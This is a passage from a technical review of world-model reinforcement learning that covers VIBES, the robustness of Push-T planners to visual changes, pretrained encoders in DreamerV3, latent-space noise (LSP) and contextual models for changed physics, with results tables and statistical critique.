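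The video behind the cup creates no such gap, because both networks predict the next latent state rather than the next image. Knowledge of the video therefore helps the adversary only if the encoder has already put the video into the latent state. Dreamer's decoder, by contrast, has to reconstruct each image from the latent state alone, so the state must hold any past information that helps reconstruct the current image.

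Each round of training first updates the encoder, dynamics model and reward model with the adversary's parameters frozen, then updates the adversary to improve its predictions. The adversary's learning rate is three times the encoder's, to keep it close to its optimum $\psi^*$. On Cheetah Run, the adversary's advantage over the dynamics model shrank about fifteenfold during training but never vanished, so the adversarial term continued to provide a gradient.

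The VIBES encoder outputs 50 numbers, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise limits how much information the latent state can carry. The limit is about 191 bits per step by Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. The random part of the latent state in the 12-million-parameter DreamerV3 carries at most 128 bits, so the VIBES limit is no tighter. A loose limit may be enough, since no term in the VIBES objective rewards storing the background.

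### What the theorems prove

Freed and colleagues call a latent state sufficient if the full history adds nothing to its predictions of the reward and the next latent state. They prove that a sufficient encoder groups histories into a bisimulation. They also prove that every global optimum of $\mathcal{L}$ is sufficient if the networks can represent a sufficient solution, the adversary is optimal and the data cover all histories and actions.

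VIBES does not meet the first of these conditions. Because of Gaussian noise, any history can, with tiny probability, produce the same latent state as any other. Any latent state could therefore have come from two histories with different rewards, so no prediction based on it can be exactly right for both. The latent state could be exactly sufficient only if the reward did not depend on the history.

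A more general theorem covers the noisy encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = C - \Delta(\phi) - M(\theta, \phi)$$

$C$ is a constant. $\Delta$ measures the information about the next latent state and the reward that is in the history but not in the current latent state. $M$ measures how far the dynamics and reward models fall short of the best predictions possible from the latent state. Neither $\Delta$ nor $M$ can be negative, so maximising $\mathcal{L}$ reduces both. The result assumes an optimal adversary and leaves out a clipping step that the implementation uses for stability.

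None of this proves that VIBES discards distractors such as a video, so that has to be tested by experiment. An encoder that stored the entire history would also be sufficient, and putting every history in its own group is a valid bisimulation, though a useless one. Only the noise favours an encoder that leaves information out, and the theory does not describe the noise's effect. The researchers also have no bound on how much return an agent loses for a given $\Delta$, and they cannot measure $\Delta$ directly.

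### Results on the Distracting Control Suite

The main experiment uses the suite's easy setting, in which the camera, colours and background all change during training. Four videos play during training and four others during the test, so the test videos are new examples of a type of distractor seen in training. The table gives mean returns after 500,000 environment steps, with 95% confidence intervals. CURL and CoRe are contrastive methods, and their scores come from earlier work.

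| Agent | Mean | Ball in cup | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without adversary | 606 ± 27 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 ± 38 | 798 | 499 | 423 | 713 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 ± 49 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
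| CURL | 391 ± 22 | 102 | 432 | 233 | 648 | 253 | 678 |
| DreamerV3, 12 million parameters | 277 ± 10 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |

The version of VIBES with reconstruction gives the cleanest evidence against the pixel loss, because it keeps the architecture and changes the objective. Its mean score is 417. Removing the decoder without adding the adversary raises the mean to 606, and the adversary adds another 95 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from no longer predicting pixels. DreamerV3 scores 277, and the gap between it and the reconstruction version must come from design differences other than the adversarial objective, such as the separate recurrent network in the encoder.

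Reconstruction lowers scores where the reward depends on something small. The drop is 700 points on the task with the ball and 570 on Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target. On Cheetah and Walker, where the reward depends on the robot's whole body, the version with reconstruction does about as well as VIBES or slightly better. This pattern is consistent with the explanation based on pixel count, but Freed and colleagues don't establish when reconstruction remains competitive.

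VIBES has a significantly higher overall mean than HRSSM, but Reacher is the only individual task on which its lead is significant. Over the other five tasks, the mean is 655 for VIBES and 599 for HRSSM. On Walker, VIBES is significantly worse than both CoRe and CURL. A plausible reason for its success on Reacher is that methods that concentrate on what the agent controls tend to miss the target, which moves to a new place each episode and never responds to the agent. The reward cannot be predicted without the target.

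The adversary should matter least when the physics is deterministic and the images show everything relevant. In that case, the best possible prediction of the next latent state has a fixed uncertainty, so the adversary's term is constant. The simulator is deterministic, but a moving background or camera can obscure the robot, which may be why the adversary still helps.

Freed and colleagues also rendered the same Reacher movements over ten different videos and mapped the latent states in two dimensions. The map changed clearly between movements but hardly at all between videos.

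Scores from other studies of distracted control are not directly comparable with those in this table, because the videos, the other distractors and the training budgets all differ. On Walker Walk, for example, DreamerV3 scores 165 in Burchi and Timofte's tests, 327 in Zhang and colleagues' tests with ordered video, and 547 here.

### When the background stands still

A second experiment in the same paper weakens the case against reconstruction. In Realistic ManiSkill, a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of a real indoor scene that stays fixed for the whole episode. Training and testing use the same pool of 88 scenes, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar backgrounds.

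The table shows returns with 95% confidence intervals. The last four rows come from the HRSSM paper. RePo has no visual loss and relies on predicting rewards and dynamics from a restricted latent state.

| Agent | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| VIBES without adversary | 1.4 million | 509 ± 81 | 365 ± 261 |
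| DreamerV3, smaller | 0.7 million | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 |
| TIA | 13.8 million | 274 ± 196 | 47 ± 26 |
| Denoised MDP | 7.5 million | 155 ± 80 | 71 ± 31 |
| RePo | 1.7 million | 83 ± 18 | 92 ± 70 |

The larger DreamerV3, with its ordinary reconstruction loss, has the highest mean on both tasks. Its lead over VIBES is not statistically significant, and it had about 203,000 interactions with the environment to VIBES's 100,000, for the same number of training updates. But it far outscores four methods that other researchers designed to ignore backgrounds. These results suggest that Sun and colleagues took a risk when they left DreamerV3 out of their comparisons, reasoning that HRSSM had already beaten it.

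DreamerV3's policy found the cube and the tap even though its latent states still encoded the background. Freed and colleagues took frames from many episodes and, for each one, found the five nearest latent states in other episodes. For DreamerV3, about 41% of these neighbours showed the same indoor scene as the original frame, on both Lift Cube and Turn Faucet. For VIBES, the shares were 8% and 6%. An encoder unaffected by the background would score about 1%. Frames lie close together in DreamerV3's latent space largely because they share a room.

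A latent state can evidently contain much irrelevant detail and still support good control. Sun and colleagues' explanation accounts for this fairly well. A fixed room is new information only at the start of an episode. After that, the model's memory can hold it, the dynamics predictor can predict it, and each new image mainly adds information about the arm. A video, by contrast, adds new irrelevant detail at every step.

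Capacity probably matters as well. The smaller DreamerV3 earned only 105 on Turn Faucet, and VIBES did far better with less than a third of the larger model's parameters. But without a test against a plain background, it is unclear how much of the small model's failure came from the room backgrounds and how much from the difficulty of turning a faucet.

### A state shaped by one reward

Ignoring whatever does not affect the reward is efficient only while the reward stays the same. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the latent state in VIBES may lack information another task needs, in which case the agent has to relearn its representation. Dreamer 4 instead learns from video before using any reward. Its representation can serve many tasks, but it needs a far larger model and far more data.

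In VIBES's latent space on Reacher, the nearest neighbours of a frame included frames in which the arm and the target had both rotated by the same angle about the centre. The same joint commands reach the target in each of these frames, and the encoder appears to have merged them. If a new task rewarded the arm for pointing to the top of the image, the agent would need the absolute angle, which this encoder had learned to leave out.

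## What happens when the test images look different?

Most of the agents tested against video backgrounds had already trained with such videos. In recent tests, planners and Dreamer agents that had trained on a scene with only one appearance could lose most of their performance when that appearance changed. Encoders pretrained on large image collections often reduced the loss, though not for every kind of change.

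### Planning on Push-T

Maes and colleagues tested planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat canvas. They trained five agents on the same recordings of an expert. In each trial, the agent receives a start image and a goal image from 25 steps later in the same recording, so the goal is always reachable within the agent's 50-step limit.

The world models plan with the cross-entropy method, using 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Each plan covers 25 steps, and the agent carries out the whole plan before searching again. An episode allows only two plans, so an agent that misreads the first image can correct itself only once.

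| Agent | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel (LeWM) | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| GCBC | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | 12% | 4% |

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) imitates the expert's actions without a world model. In OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot arm moves a cube. The paper reports 50 trials for these comparisons, so LeWM and DINO-WM differ by one success on Push-T.

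On Push-T, TD-MPC2 had only the expert's recordings to learn from. Maes and colleagues suspect that it scored low because it chose actions unlike the expert's, for which its predictions were wrong. A two-dimensional map of its latent states shows its trajectories quickly leaving the region that the recordings cover. A programming error is probably not the cause, because the same code worked well on the Control Suite when TD-MPC2 could collect its own data.

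### Thirteen changes to the scene

Maes and colleagues then changed one property of the scene at a time and tested three of the models without further training. The marker in the table below is a green shape on the canvas. The planner takes its goal from an image, so the marker does not affect what counts as success.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
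| Colour of marker | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Colour of agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of canvas | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of marker | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Size of agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Angle of marker | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| Angle of agent | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| Position of marker | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
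| Shape of block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Velocity of agent | 16% | 16% | 14% |

LeWM and PLDM lose more than half of their successes in most rows. Even changing the colour of the irrelevant marker cuts LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 14%. Some of the other changes, such as a larger agent or a differently shaped block, also alter where contact happens, so the physics the model learned may be wrong as well.

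The scores in the first row are far below the 94%, 78% and 92% that the same models reached earlier. According to the appendix, this is because these trials take their start and goal images from recordings of a random policy instead of the expert. A random policy leaves the agent and the block in arrangements that may never appear in the expert's recordings. Every score in the table therefore includes the effect of unfamiliar states, and the rows below the first also include the effect of a changed scene.

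The low starting point matters most for DINO-WM, which can lose at most 20 percentage points. Averaged over the 13 changes, DINO-WM has the lowest success rate, at 12.9% compared with 18.6% for both LeWM and PLDM. But it is the most robust of the three by relative drop, keeping 65% of its original successes while LeWM and PLDM keep 37%.

### Sampling error in the table

The paper does not give a trial count for this table, but the percentages suggest 50 trials for every entry except one. Those entries are all even whole numbers, as 50 trials would produce. The exception, 50.8%, cannot come from 50 trials but matches 130 successes in 256, the trial count for another analysis in the paper.

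On that reading, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the two scores of 50.8% and about 11 points for a score of 20%. LeWM's drops are all too large to be due to chance. So are PLDM's, except with the new agent shape, which had no visible effect on its score.

DINO-WM starts with about 10 successes in 50 trials, so it would have to lose roughly four-fifths of them before the difference became statistically significant. Only the drops for changes to the agent's size and the marker's position are that large, and with 13 comparisons, one of them could easily be due to chance. DINO-WM's scores barely change under new object colours, so it may be robust to them, but its true success rate could also have halved.

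Pooled across the four colour changes, DINO-WM scores 16.5%, LeWM 13.5% and PLDM 10.5%. DINO-WM is ahead even in absolute terms, but the differences are within sampling error.

### Background colours and distractor squares

Maes and colleagues also tested LeWM with canvas colours from around the whole colour wheel. Success stayed high near the original white and fell sharply towards strong red, blue and purple. Green backgrounds did much less harm. The researchers note that the marker is also green, and suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between background and foreground instead of the geometry of the task. The encoder had also seen green in training, which could by itself explain the exception.

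Another test added solid squares at random positions in the image. All the models tested tolerated a few squares, but as more were added, success fell faster and faster, roughly quadratically. This test combines two problems, because a square is an unfamiliar object and can also hide the agent or the block.

### Why prediction error is a poor warning sign

Maes and colleagues tested whether planners fail when their world models predict badly. They measured the mean squared error of LeWM's and PLDM's predictions along each trajectory, using 256 trajectories in each of four conditions: expert recordings used for training, expert recordings held out from training, random-policy recordings, and random-policy recordings with all the scene properties changed at once.

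The prediction errors grew from one condition to the next. But within each condition, successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors, so a low error did not mean the plan would work. The researchers conclude that plans fail mainly because the inputs are unfamiliar, not because the prediction errors are large.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the result, because unfamiliar inputs also raise the error. A narrower explanation is that a planner needs the model to rank action sequences correctly, and average error doesn't measure this. A model can be inaccurate about every sequence and still rank the best one first.

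The prediction error is also a distance between latent states, so it depends on the encoder. If a red canvas makes the encoder stop encoding the block's position, the latent state hardly changes when the block moves. It is then easy to predict, and the error is small. The plan still fails because neither the predicted latent state nor the goal's latent state contains the block's position. A small error shows only that the dynamics model predicts the encoder's output accurately, and a change of appearance can make that output wrong.

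### Frozen features and object slots

If the encoder is the weak point, an encoder trained on a wide range of images should do better. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compares three planners on Push-T and OGBench-Cube, using Maes and colleagues' platform and nearly the same planner settings.

Two of the planners are LeWM and DINO-WM. LeWM learns its encoder from the task recordings and represents each whole image as one vector. DINO-WM uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder and keeps the features for each image patch.

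The third planner, SlotContrast-WM, is object-centric. Its latent state is a small set of vectors called slots, each of which should describe one object. The frozen encoder DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, first turns the image into patch features. In a step called slot attention, the slots then compete to account for the patches, so that one slot ends up with the agent, one with the block and others with the rest of the scene. A contrastive loss keeps each slot on the same object from frame to frame. The dynamics model predicts the next slots, and the planner minimises their distance from the slots of the goal image:

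$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\hat{z}_k - z_{k,\text{goal}}\big\|^2$$

$K$ is the number of slots, four for Push-T, and $\hat{z}_k$ is the predicted content of slot $k$. The formula makes sense only if slot $k$ represents the same object in both images, which is why consistency over time matters.

In the familiar scene, SlotContrast-WM succeeded in 84.7% of Push-T trials, with 50 goals and three training runs. To succeed, the agent and block had to end within a combined 20 pixels of their goal positions, with the block within 20 degrees of its goal angle. When Nazirjonov and colleagues trained world models on encoders saved at different stages of training, success correlated at 0.96 with a standard measure of how well the slots separated objects, though gains levelled off once the separation was good.

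Earlier object-centric planners used two aids that good slots made unnecessary: the agent's own position as an extra input, and a training task in which the model predicted hidden slots from visible ones. With VideoSAUR, an older encoder that mixes objects between slots, success was 74.7% without the aids and 85.3% with both. With SlotContrast, hiding slots during training lowered success unless the model also received the position input. Without that input, success fell from 84.7% with no hidden slots to 72.0% with one and 34.0% with two.

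The robustness tests changed colours, sizes and shapes on Push-T, and colours, cube size, lighting and camera angle on OGBench-Cube. The paper shows the results in charts and describes them as follows.

| Change | SlotContrast-WM | DINO-WM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appearance, Push-T | Highest success | Moderate drop | Collapse |
| Background colour, Push-T | Difficult | Difficult | Largest drop |
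| Object shape, Push-T | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cube and arm, OGBench-Cube | Close to original | Close to original | Fairly robust |
| Background and camera, OGBench-Cube | Close to original | Close to original | Close to random play |

OGBench-Cube is an easy test, because a random policy already succeeds in 48% of trials, compared with 2% on Push-T. All three planners fail on new shapes, probably because the shapes change how the objects push each other, which no visual encoder can correct.

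Both robust models use frozen pretrained features, which Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest are an important source of the robustness. The comparison does not isolate the effect of these features, however. LeWM is trained differently from DINO-WM, but it also compresses the image to one vector, which a new background can alter completely. The slot model's lead over DINO-WM could come from its newer image encoder rather than its slots. Testing DINO-WM with DINOv3 features would separate these two explanations.

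### Do the two Push-T studies conflict?

Maes and colleagues conclude that current world models are brittle, while Nazirjonov and colleagues find two of them fairly robust to new appearances. Most of this difference comes from baseline performance. In the first study, DINO-WM succeeds in only 20% of the random-policy trials before any visual change, so it looks weak throughout. But its success rate stays at 18% to 20% when an object changes colour and falls to 10% when the canvas changes colour, which fits the pattern in the second study. LeWM's performance collapses in both studies.

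The two studies differ more on shape. In the first study, a new agent shape hardly affected PLDM or DINO-WM, whereas every model in the second study failed when shapes changed. The second study did not include PLDM, and it grouped changes to the agent with changes to the block. Changes to the block hurt all the models in the first study too.

The first study also shows a limit of frozen features that the second could not detect. When the test used a random policy's recordings instead of the expert's, LeWM fell from 94% to 50.8% and DINO-WM from 92% to 20%. The gap between the models is too large to be sampling error. DINOv2 may recognise a block of any colour, but DINO-WM still has to learn from the expert's recordings how the block moves, and the features do not seem to help with arrangements that the expert never produced.

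### Pretrained encoders in Dreamer

Researchers have tried the same idea in agents that learn from rewards, at first with discouraging results. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schneider, Krug and colleagues replaced most of the image encoder in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with a frozen pretrained one, followed by a single trainable layer. They tested eight kinds of published encoder, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The ten tasks included robot control, manipulation and searching for objects in a set of rooms.

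The pretrained encoders did not speed up learning, and agents that learned their encoder from scratch also did better on average in the test scenes. Even encoders pretrained on images from the tasks themselves did worse than those learned from scratch.

To explain this, Schneider and colleagues examined world models trained on a pendulum swing-up task. Pretrained encoders led to about the same dynamics errors (errors in predicting the next latent state) but larger reward errors. Across agents, performance correlated more strongly with reward error (−0.66) than with dynamics error (−0.22). Pretraining on general images does not train an encoder to separate situations by reward, and a frozen encoder cannot learn to do so later. The correlation compares reward errors on one task with performance on many, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

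The choice of test scenes may matter more. Schneider and colleagues trained their agents on 80% of the available colours, sizes or arrangements and tested them on the other 20%. The test colours were new, but the agents had already seen colours vary during training. An encoder trained from scratch could therefore learn to ignore colour, so pretraining had little to add.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this kind of test and added "hard" shifts, which change something that stayed constant throughout training. They tested DreamerV3 with three alternative encoders: its own convolutional encoder, DINOv2 and CLIP. They froze the pretrained encoders, fine-tuned the last quarter of their layers, or fine-tuned all the layers, and trained three agents in each configuration.

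In the first task, a robot arm picks up household objects from a table. New objects and positions lowered the return by only 4.7% on average, and the from-scratch agent did best, as in the earlier study. The hard shift added a darker wood texture to the table. In the second task, a car drives on a motorway. The agents trained in clear weather, and the tests added fog and rain, with darkness in the strongest versions.

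The table shows how much return each agent lost relative to its own score in the training scene, on a scale where random play is zero. A loss above 100% means the agent did worse than random play.

| Hard shift | DreamerV3 from scratch | Smallest drop with a pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partly fine-tuned) |
| Driving, weak shift | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
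| Driving, strong shift | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

On the new table, both the from-scratch agent and the fully fine-tuned agents tended to turn their wrist cameras away from the table. The fully fine-tuned agents coped with the weak weather shift but collapsed under the strong one. The pretrained weights themselves seem to protect the agent, rather than the pretrained encoders' larger size or sharper input images compared with Dreamer's own encoder. The fully fine-tuned encoders are the same size as the frozen ones and receive the same images, yet they lost most of the benefit.

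To measure how much of the pretraining survived fine-tuning, Jones and colleagues used each encoder's features to classify ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell after partial fine-tuning and was very poor after full fine-tuning. Across the six pretrained configurations, accuracy correlated with return under the hardest shifts, with coefficients of 0.86 to 0.92. With so few configurations, the strength of the relationship is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the comparison above.

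Freezing the whole encoder is not always best. Frozen CLIP drove badly even in clear weather, perhaps because the researchers used its single summary vector, which contains little information about where other cars are. Partial fine-tuning gave the highest return under the hardest shift in three of the four combinations of encoder and task. It also reduced the error in predicting rewards, the weakness that Schneider and colleagues had identified. Neither study found that pretraining made the agents learn faster.

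The two results are consistent if pretraining mainly supplies experience that the training scenes lack, since it would then help a lot only when those scenes don't already vary in the relevant way. However, two tasks and one new table texture are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither study compared pretraining with randomly recolouring the training images, which takes less compute.

### Where unfamiliar images land in the latent space

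These studies measure how much performance an agent loses, but Zelezetsky and colleagues looked at what happens inside the encoder. They built a simple two-dimensional platform game where they could change the background, add distractors that look like the agent, or change the agent's appearance without affecting the physics or the reward.

Researchers trained an agent on one appearance and froze its encoder, which turns each image into a vector of 256 features. They then applied principal component analysis to the training images' features. This method finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first direction accounted for about 60% of the variation, and the first ten together accounted for more than 88%.

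An unfamiliar background could in principle push the features in any of the 256 directions. To see where it did, the researchers compared the mean position of training and test images along each one. The share of the shift that falls in the first $K$ directions is

$$E^K_\mu = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\mu_i^{\text{test}}-\mu_i^{\text{train}}\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{256}\big(\mu_i^{\text{test}}-\mu_i^{\text{train}}\big)^2}$$

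where $\mu_i$ is the mean along direction $i$. If a shift spread evenly over all directions, the first ten would contain about 4% of it. They contained 87.5% for new backgrounds, 96.1% for distractors and 85.2% for a new agent appearance. Changes in the spread of the features were even more concentrated.

So the encoder represented the new background using the differences it had already learned to encode, moving the features along directions that had described the agent's position or the layout of the level. The policy then received an unusual combination of values that had each appeared in training.

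Two details of the method inflate these percentages. The test images all showed one fixed game state, while the training images showed many. A single state usually lies some way from the average, mostly along the same leading directions, so part of the measured shift may have nothing to do with appearance. The measure for spread also squares the changes in variance, so directions with a large variance tend to dominate it. If one variance rises from 100 to 110 and another from 0.1 to 1, the first adds more than 100 times as much to the total, although the second has grown tenfold.

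Other checks support the main finding. The leading directions of the test images were nearly the same as those of the training images. The pattern also appeared on five ProcGen games and on two tasks from the Distracting Control Suite with video backgrounds. On the control tasks, the first ten directions contained 94% to 98% of the mean shift for encoders trained on the task.

Frozen DINOv2 features behaved in the same way under mild changes, but strong video backgrounds increasingly moved them in new directions. This can be consistent with the results above, in which frozen features were more robust. An encoder that represents an unfamiliar video in separate directions may leave the features that describe the robot unchanged, whereas an encoder without separate directions has to mix the video with those features. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

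### Adding noise along the main directions

If unfamiliar images push the features along known directions, the policy can practise with such pushes during training. This is the idea behind Latent Space Perturbation, or LSP. Let $e$ be the encoder's features for an image, $v_i$ the $i$-th principal direction and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the training features along it. LSP gives the policy

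$$\hat{e} = e + \sum_{i=1}^{q} p_i\,\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i\,v_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $q$ is the number of directions and $p_i$ sets the strength. If the features have a standard deviation of 4 along a direction and $p_i$ is 0.9, the noise there has a standard deviation of 3.6. The method recomputes the directions regularly as the encoder learns, and uses no noise at test time. It needs no altered images, and in the platform game it slowed training by about 9%.

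Zelezetsky and colleagues added LSP to PPO and soft actor-critic. In the platform game, LSP raised the peak return in changed scenes by up to 20%. On ProcGen, it beat plain PPO in all five games, though another method clearly did better in Heist. On a door-opening task from RL-ViGen, the average reward in changed scenes was about 20 with LSP and 13 without it.

The gains depend on tuning. A noise strength of about 0.9 helped most in the platform game. For the ProcGen results, the researchers used the best combination of noise strength and schedule for each game, which favours LSP over a method with fixed settings.

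Adding noise of equal size in all 256 directions made the agent perform worse than adding none. The researchers take this as evidence that the choice of directions matters. But the total size of this noise was not matched to that of LSP's, and the noise far exceeded the features' small variation in some directions. A fairer control would add the same total amount of noise as LSP, but in random directions.

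LSP's design also limits how much it can help. When the researchers inverted all colours, or changed the background, distractors and agent together, the features moved partly outside the familiar directions and LSP helped less.

### Would this work in a recurrent world model?

All of these LSP results come from model-free agents that choose each action from a single frame. A Dreamer agent has a memory and trains its policy on predicted latent states. LSP would work with Dreamer only if several further conditions held.

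First, unfamiliar images would have to move Dreamer's features along their main training directions as well. Jones and colleagues mapped the random part of DreamerV3's latent state, $z_t$, in two dimensions and found that images of the familiar and the new table formed clearly separate groups when the encoder had learned from scratch. This confirms a large shift but doesn't show its direction. Since $z_t$ consists of discrete codes, the noise would probably have to be added earlier, to the continuous features from which the encoder computes them.

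A greater difficulty is that LSP draws new noise for every image, while a new background usually stays for the whole episode and shifts the features the same way in every frame. In a simplified memory that keeps 90% of its previous value and adds the new feature at each step, a constant error of 1 in the feature builds up to an error of 10. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 partly cancels out and builds up to a standard deviation of only about 2.3. A recurrent agent could therefore learn to average out the noise and still fail on a new background. To imitate a new background, the noise would have to stay constant over a whole training sequence.

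The noise must also not corrupt the physics the model has learned. The main directions describe the task as well as the scene, so noise along one of them might look exactly like a leg moving faster. A model-free policy only has to act sensibly despite the noise, but a world model also has to predict what happens next, and it will predict the wrong future if it treats the noise as real speed. Training would therefore have to pair noisy inputs with noise-free targets, so that the model learns to recover the true state from its memory of earlier frames. This is possible only where those frames contain the missing information.

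Finally, the noise can help only if it reaches the part of the agent that fails. Noise in the starting states of Dreamer's imagined rollouts might fade after a few predicted steps and give the actor little practice with disturbed states. A planner such as LeWM has no policy to train, so the noise would have to make its dynamics model and its comparison with the goal image more robust.

A direct test would be to train DreamerV3 in a plain scene, place unfamiliar videos behind the robot, and measure how far the features and the memory $h_t$ move along their main training directions. If the memory drifts into new directions but the features do not, adding noise only to the features will not be enough.

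## What happens when the physics changes?

On Push-T, planners that handled new colours well failed on new shapes, probably because the shapes changed the physics. Whenever the dynamics shift, an agent can recognise the current state perfectly and still predict the wrong next one.

A dynamics shift can also change which action is best, and it is often invisible. A walking robot on ice looks just like one on dry ground until it slips, so the agent has to infer the new physics from the results of its actions.

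### Why training on varied physics may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to vary the physics during training. But Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, explain why this can fail for a world model that receives only a few recent frames. Let $H_t$ be the last few latent states and actions, and $c$ the hidden physical parameters. If training minimises the squared error, the best possible predictor is

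$$P^\star(H_t) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid H_t)}\Big[\mathbb{E}[s_{t+1} \mid H_t, c]\Big]$$

The predictor averages over every kind of physics consistent with the recent frames. Suppose half of the training environments rotate each movement command 30 degrees to the left, half rotate it 30 degrees to the right, and the recent frames fit both. Given a command to move 10 pixels forward, the predictor outputs a movement of 8.7 pixels straight ahead, which happens in neither kind of environment.

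Dreamer is less exposed to this problem. Its dynamics predictor outputs a distribution, so it can represent both outcomes, and it can use its memory of the episode to identify which environment it is in. The two methods below make the environment easier to identify, one by giving Dreamer the parameter and the other by adding a network that infers it.

### Giving Dreamer the parameter

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* introduced the contextual RSSM, or cRSSM, in 2024. It assumes that the agent can measure the context $c$. (This $c$ is different from the continue flag $c_t$.) The sequence model now receives the context at every step:

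$$h_t = f_\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c)$$

The reward predictor, continue predictor, decoder, actor and critic also receive the context $c$. The encoder and the dynamics predictor keep their old inputs, because $c$ reaches them through $h_t$. The model can therefore use the correct gravity at each step of an imagined rollout without retaining it from earlier steps.

The study compares cRSSM with three versions of DreamerV3. The first trains with a single default value of the parameter. The second trains with varied values but doesn't receive them as input, which is domain randomisation applied to physics. The third receives the value alongside each observation, but only through the encoder, so the latent state has to retain it throughout a rollout.

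The tests use CartPole and a two-legged walking robot. Training covers gravity from 0.5 to 1.5 times Earth's, and the tests range from 0.1 to 2 times. The table includes Ball in Cup, the additional task in the DALI study below.

| Task | Parameter | Training range | Full test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Gravity | 4.9–14.7 | 0.98–19.6 |
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.35–0.75 | 0.1–1.0 |
| Walker Walk | Motor strength | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–2.0 |
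| Ball in Cup | String length | 0.15–0.45 | 0.03–0.6 |

Every image-based agent trained on varied physics interpolated well, scoring at least 0.945 inside the training range. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is an expert trained for the physics being tested. The experts received state features (measurements such as positions and speeds) even when the tested agent received images, so 1 is a demanding standard.

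Outside the training range, the scores depended on the task and the input:

| Change beyond the training range | Input | One default value | Varied, value hidden | Value added to observation | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity | Features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CartPole, gravity | Images | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CartPole, pole length | Features | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
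| CartPole, pole length | Images | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| Walker, gravity | Features | 0.561 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Walker, gravity | Images | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| Walker, motor strength | Features | 0.479 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Walker, motor strength | Images | 0.461 | 0.571 | 0.635 | 0.623 |

A longer pole changes both the physics and the picture, so the rows for pole length help to separate the two effects. An agent that trained on a single length and received state features scored 0.995 on unfamiliar lengths, so the new physics was hardly a problem. With images, its score fell to 0.059. New gravity, which leaves the picture unchanged, did little harm with either input. Most of the failure on pole length therefore seems to come from the encoder. The walking robot's scores, however, are about equally low with features and with images, which suggests that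 the physics is the main difficulty there.

The models' reconstructions also fit this account of pole length. Given a pole longer than any in training, the version with the value added to its observations redrew the longest pole from training, while cRSSM tried to add pixels to the top.

For the walking robot with image input, varying the physics during training helped more than giving the agent the physics parameter. Variation raised the score on unfamiliar motor strengths from 0.461 to 0.571, and the better of the two versions that also received the parameter reached 0.635. An agent given a motor strength of 0.1 still has to extrapolate, because its networks trained only on values from 0.5 to 1.5.

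### Inferring the parameter from recent experience

Real robots often lack a sensor for friction or motor wear. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, introduce DALI, which adds a small transformer to DreamerV3. This context encoder $g$ reads the last $K$ steps and summarises them in eight numbers:

$$u_t = g(x_{t-K:t}, a_{t-K:t-1})$$

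It learns by helping a separate network $f^w$ to predict the next observation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|x_{t+1} - f^w(x_t, a_t, u_t)\big\|^2$$

The current observation and action often leave the next observation uncertain, and knowing the gravity removes some of that uncertainty. The loss therefore rewards $u_t$ for carrying information about gravity, although training never labels it. An optional second loss requires $u_t$ and the random part of Dreamer's latent state to predict each other through linear maps:

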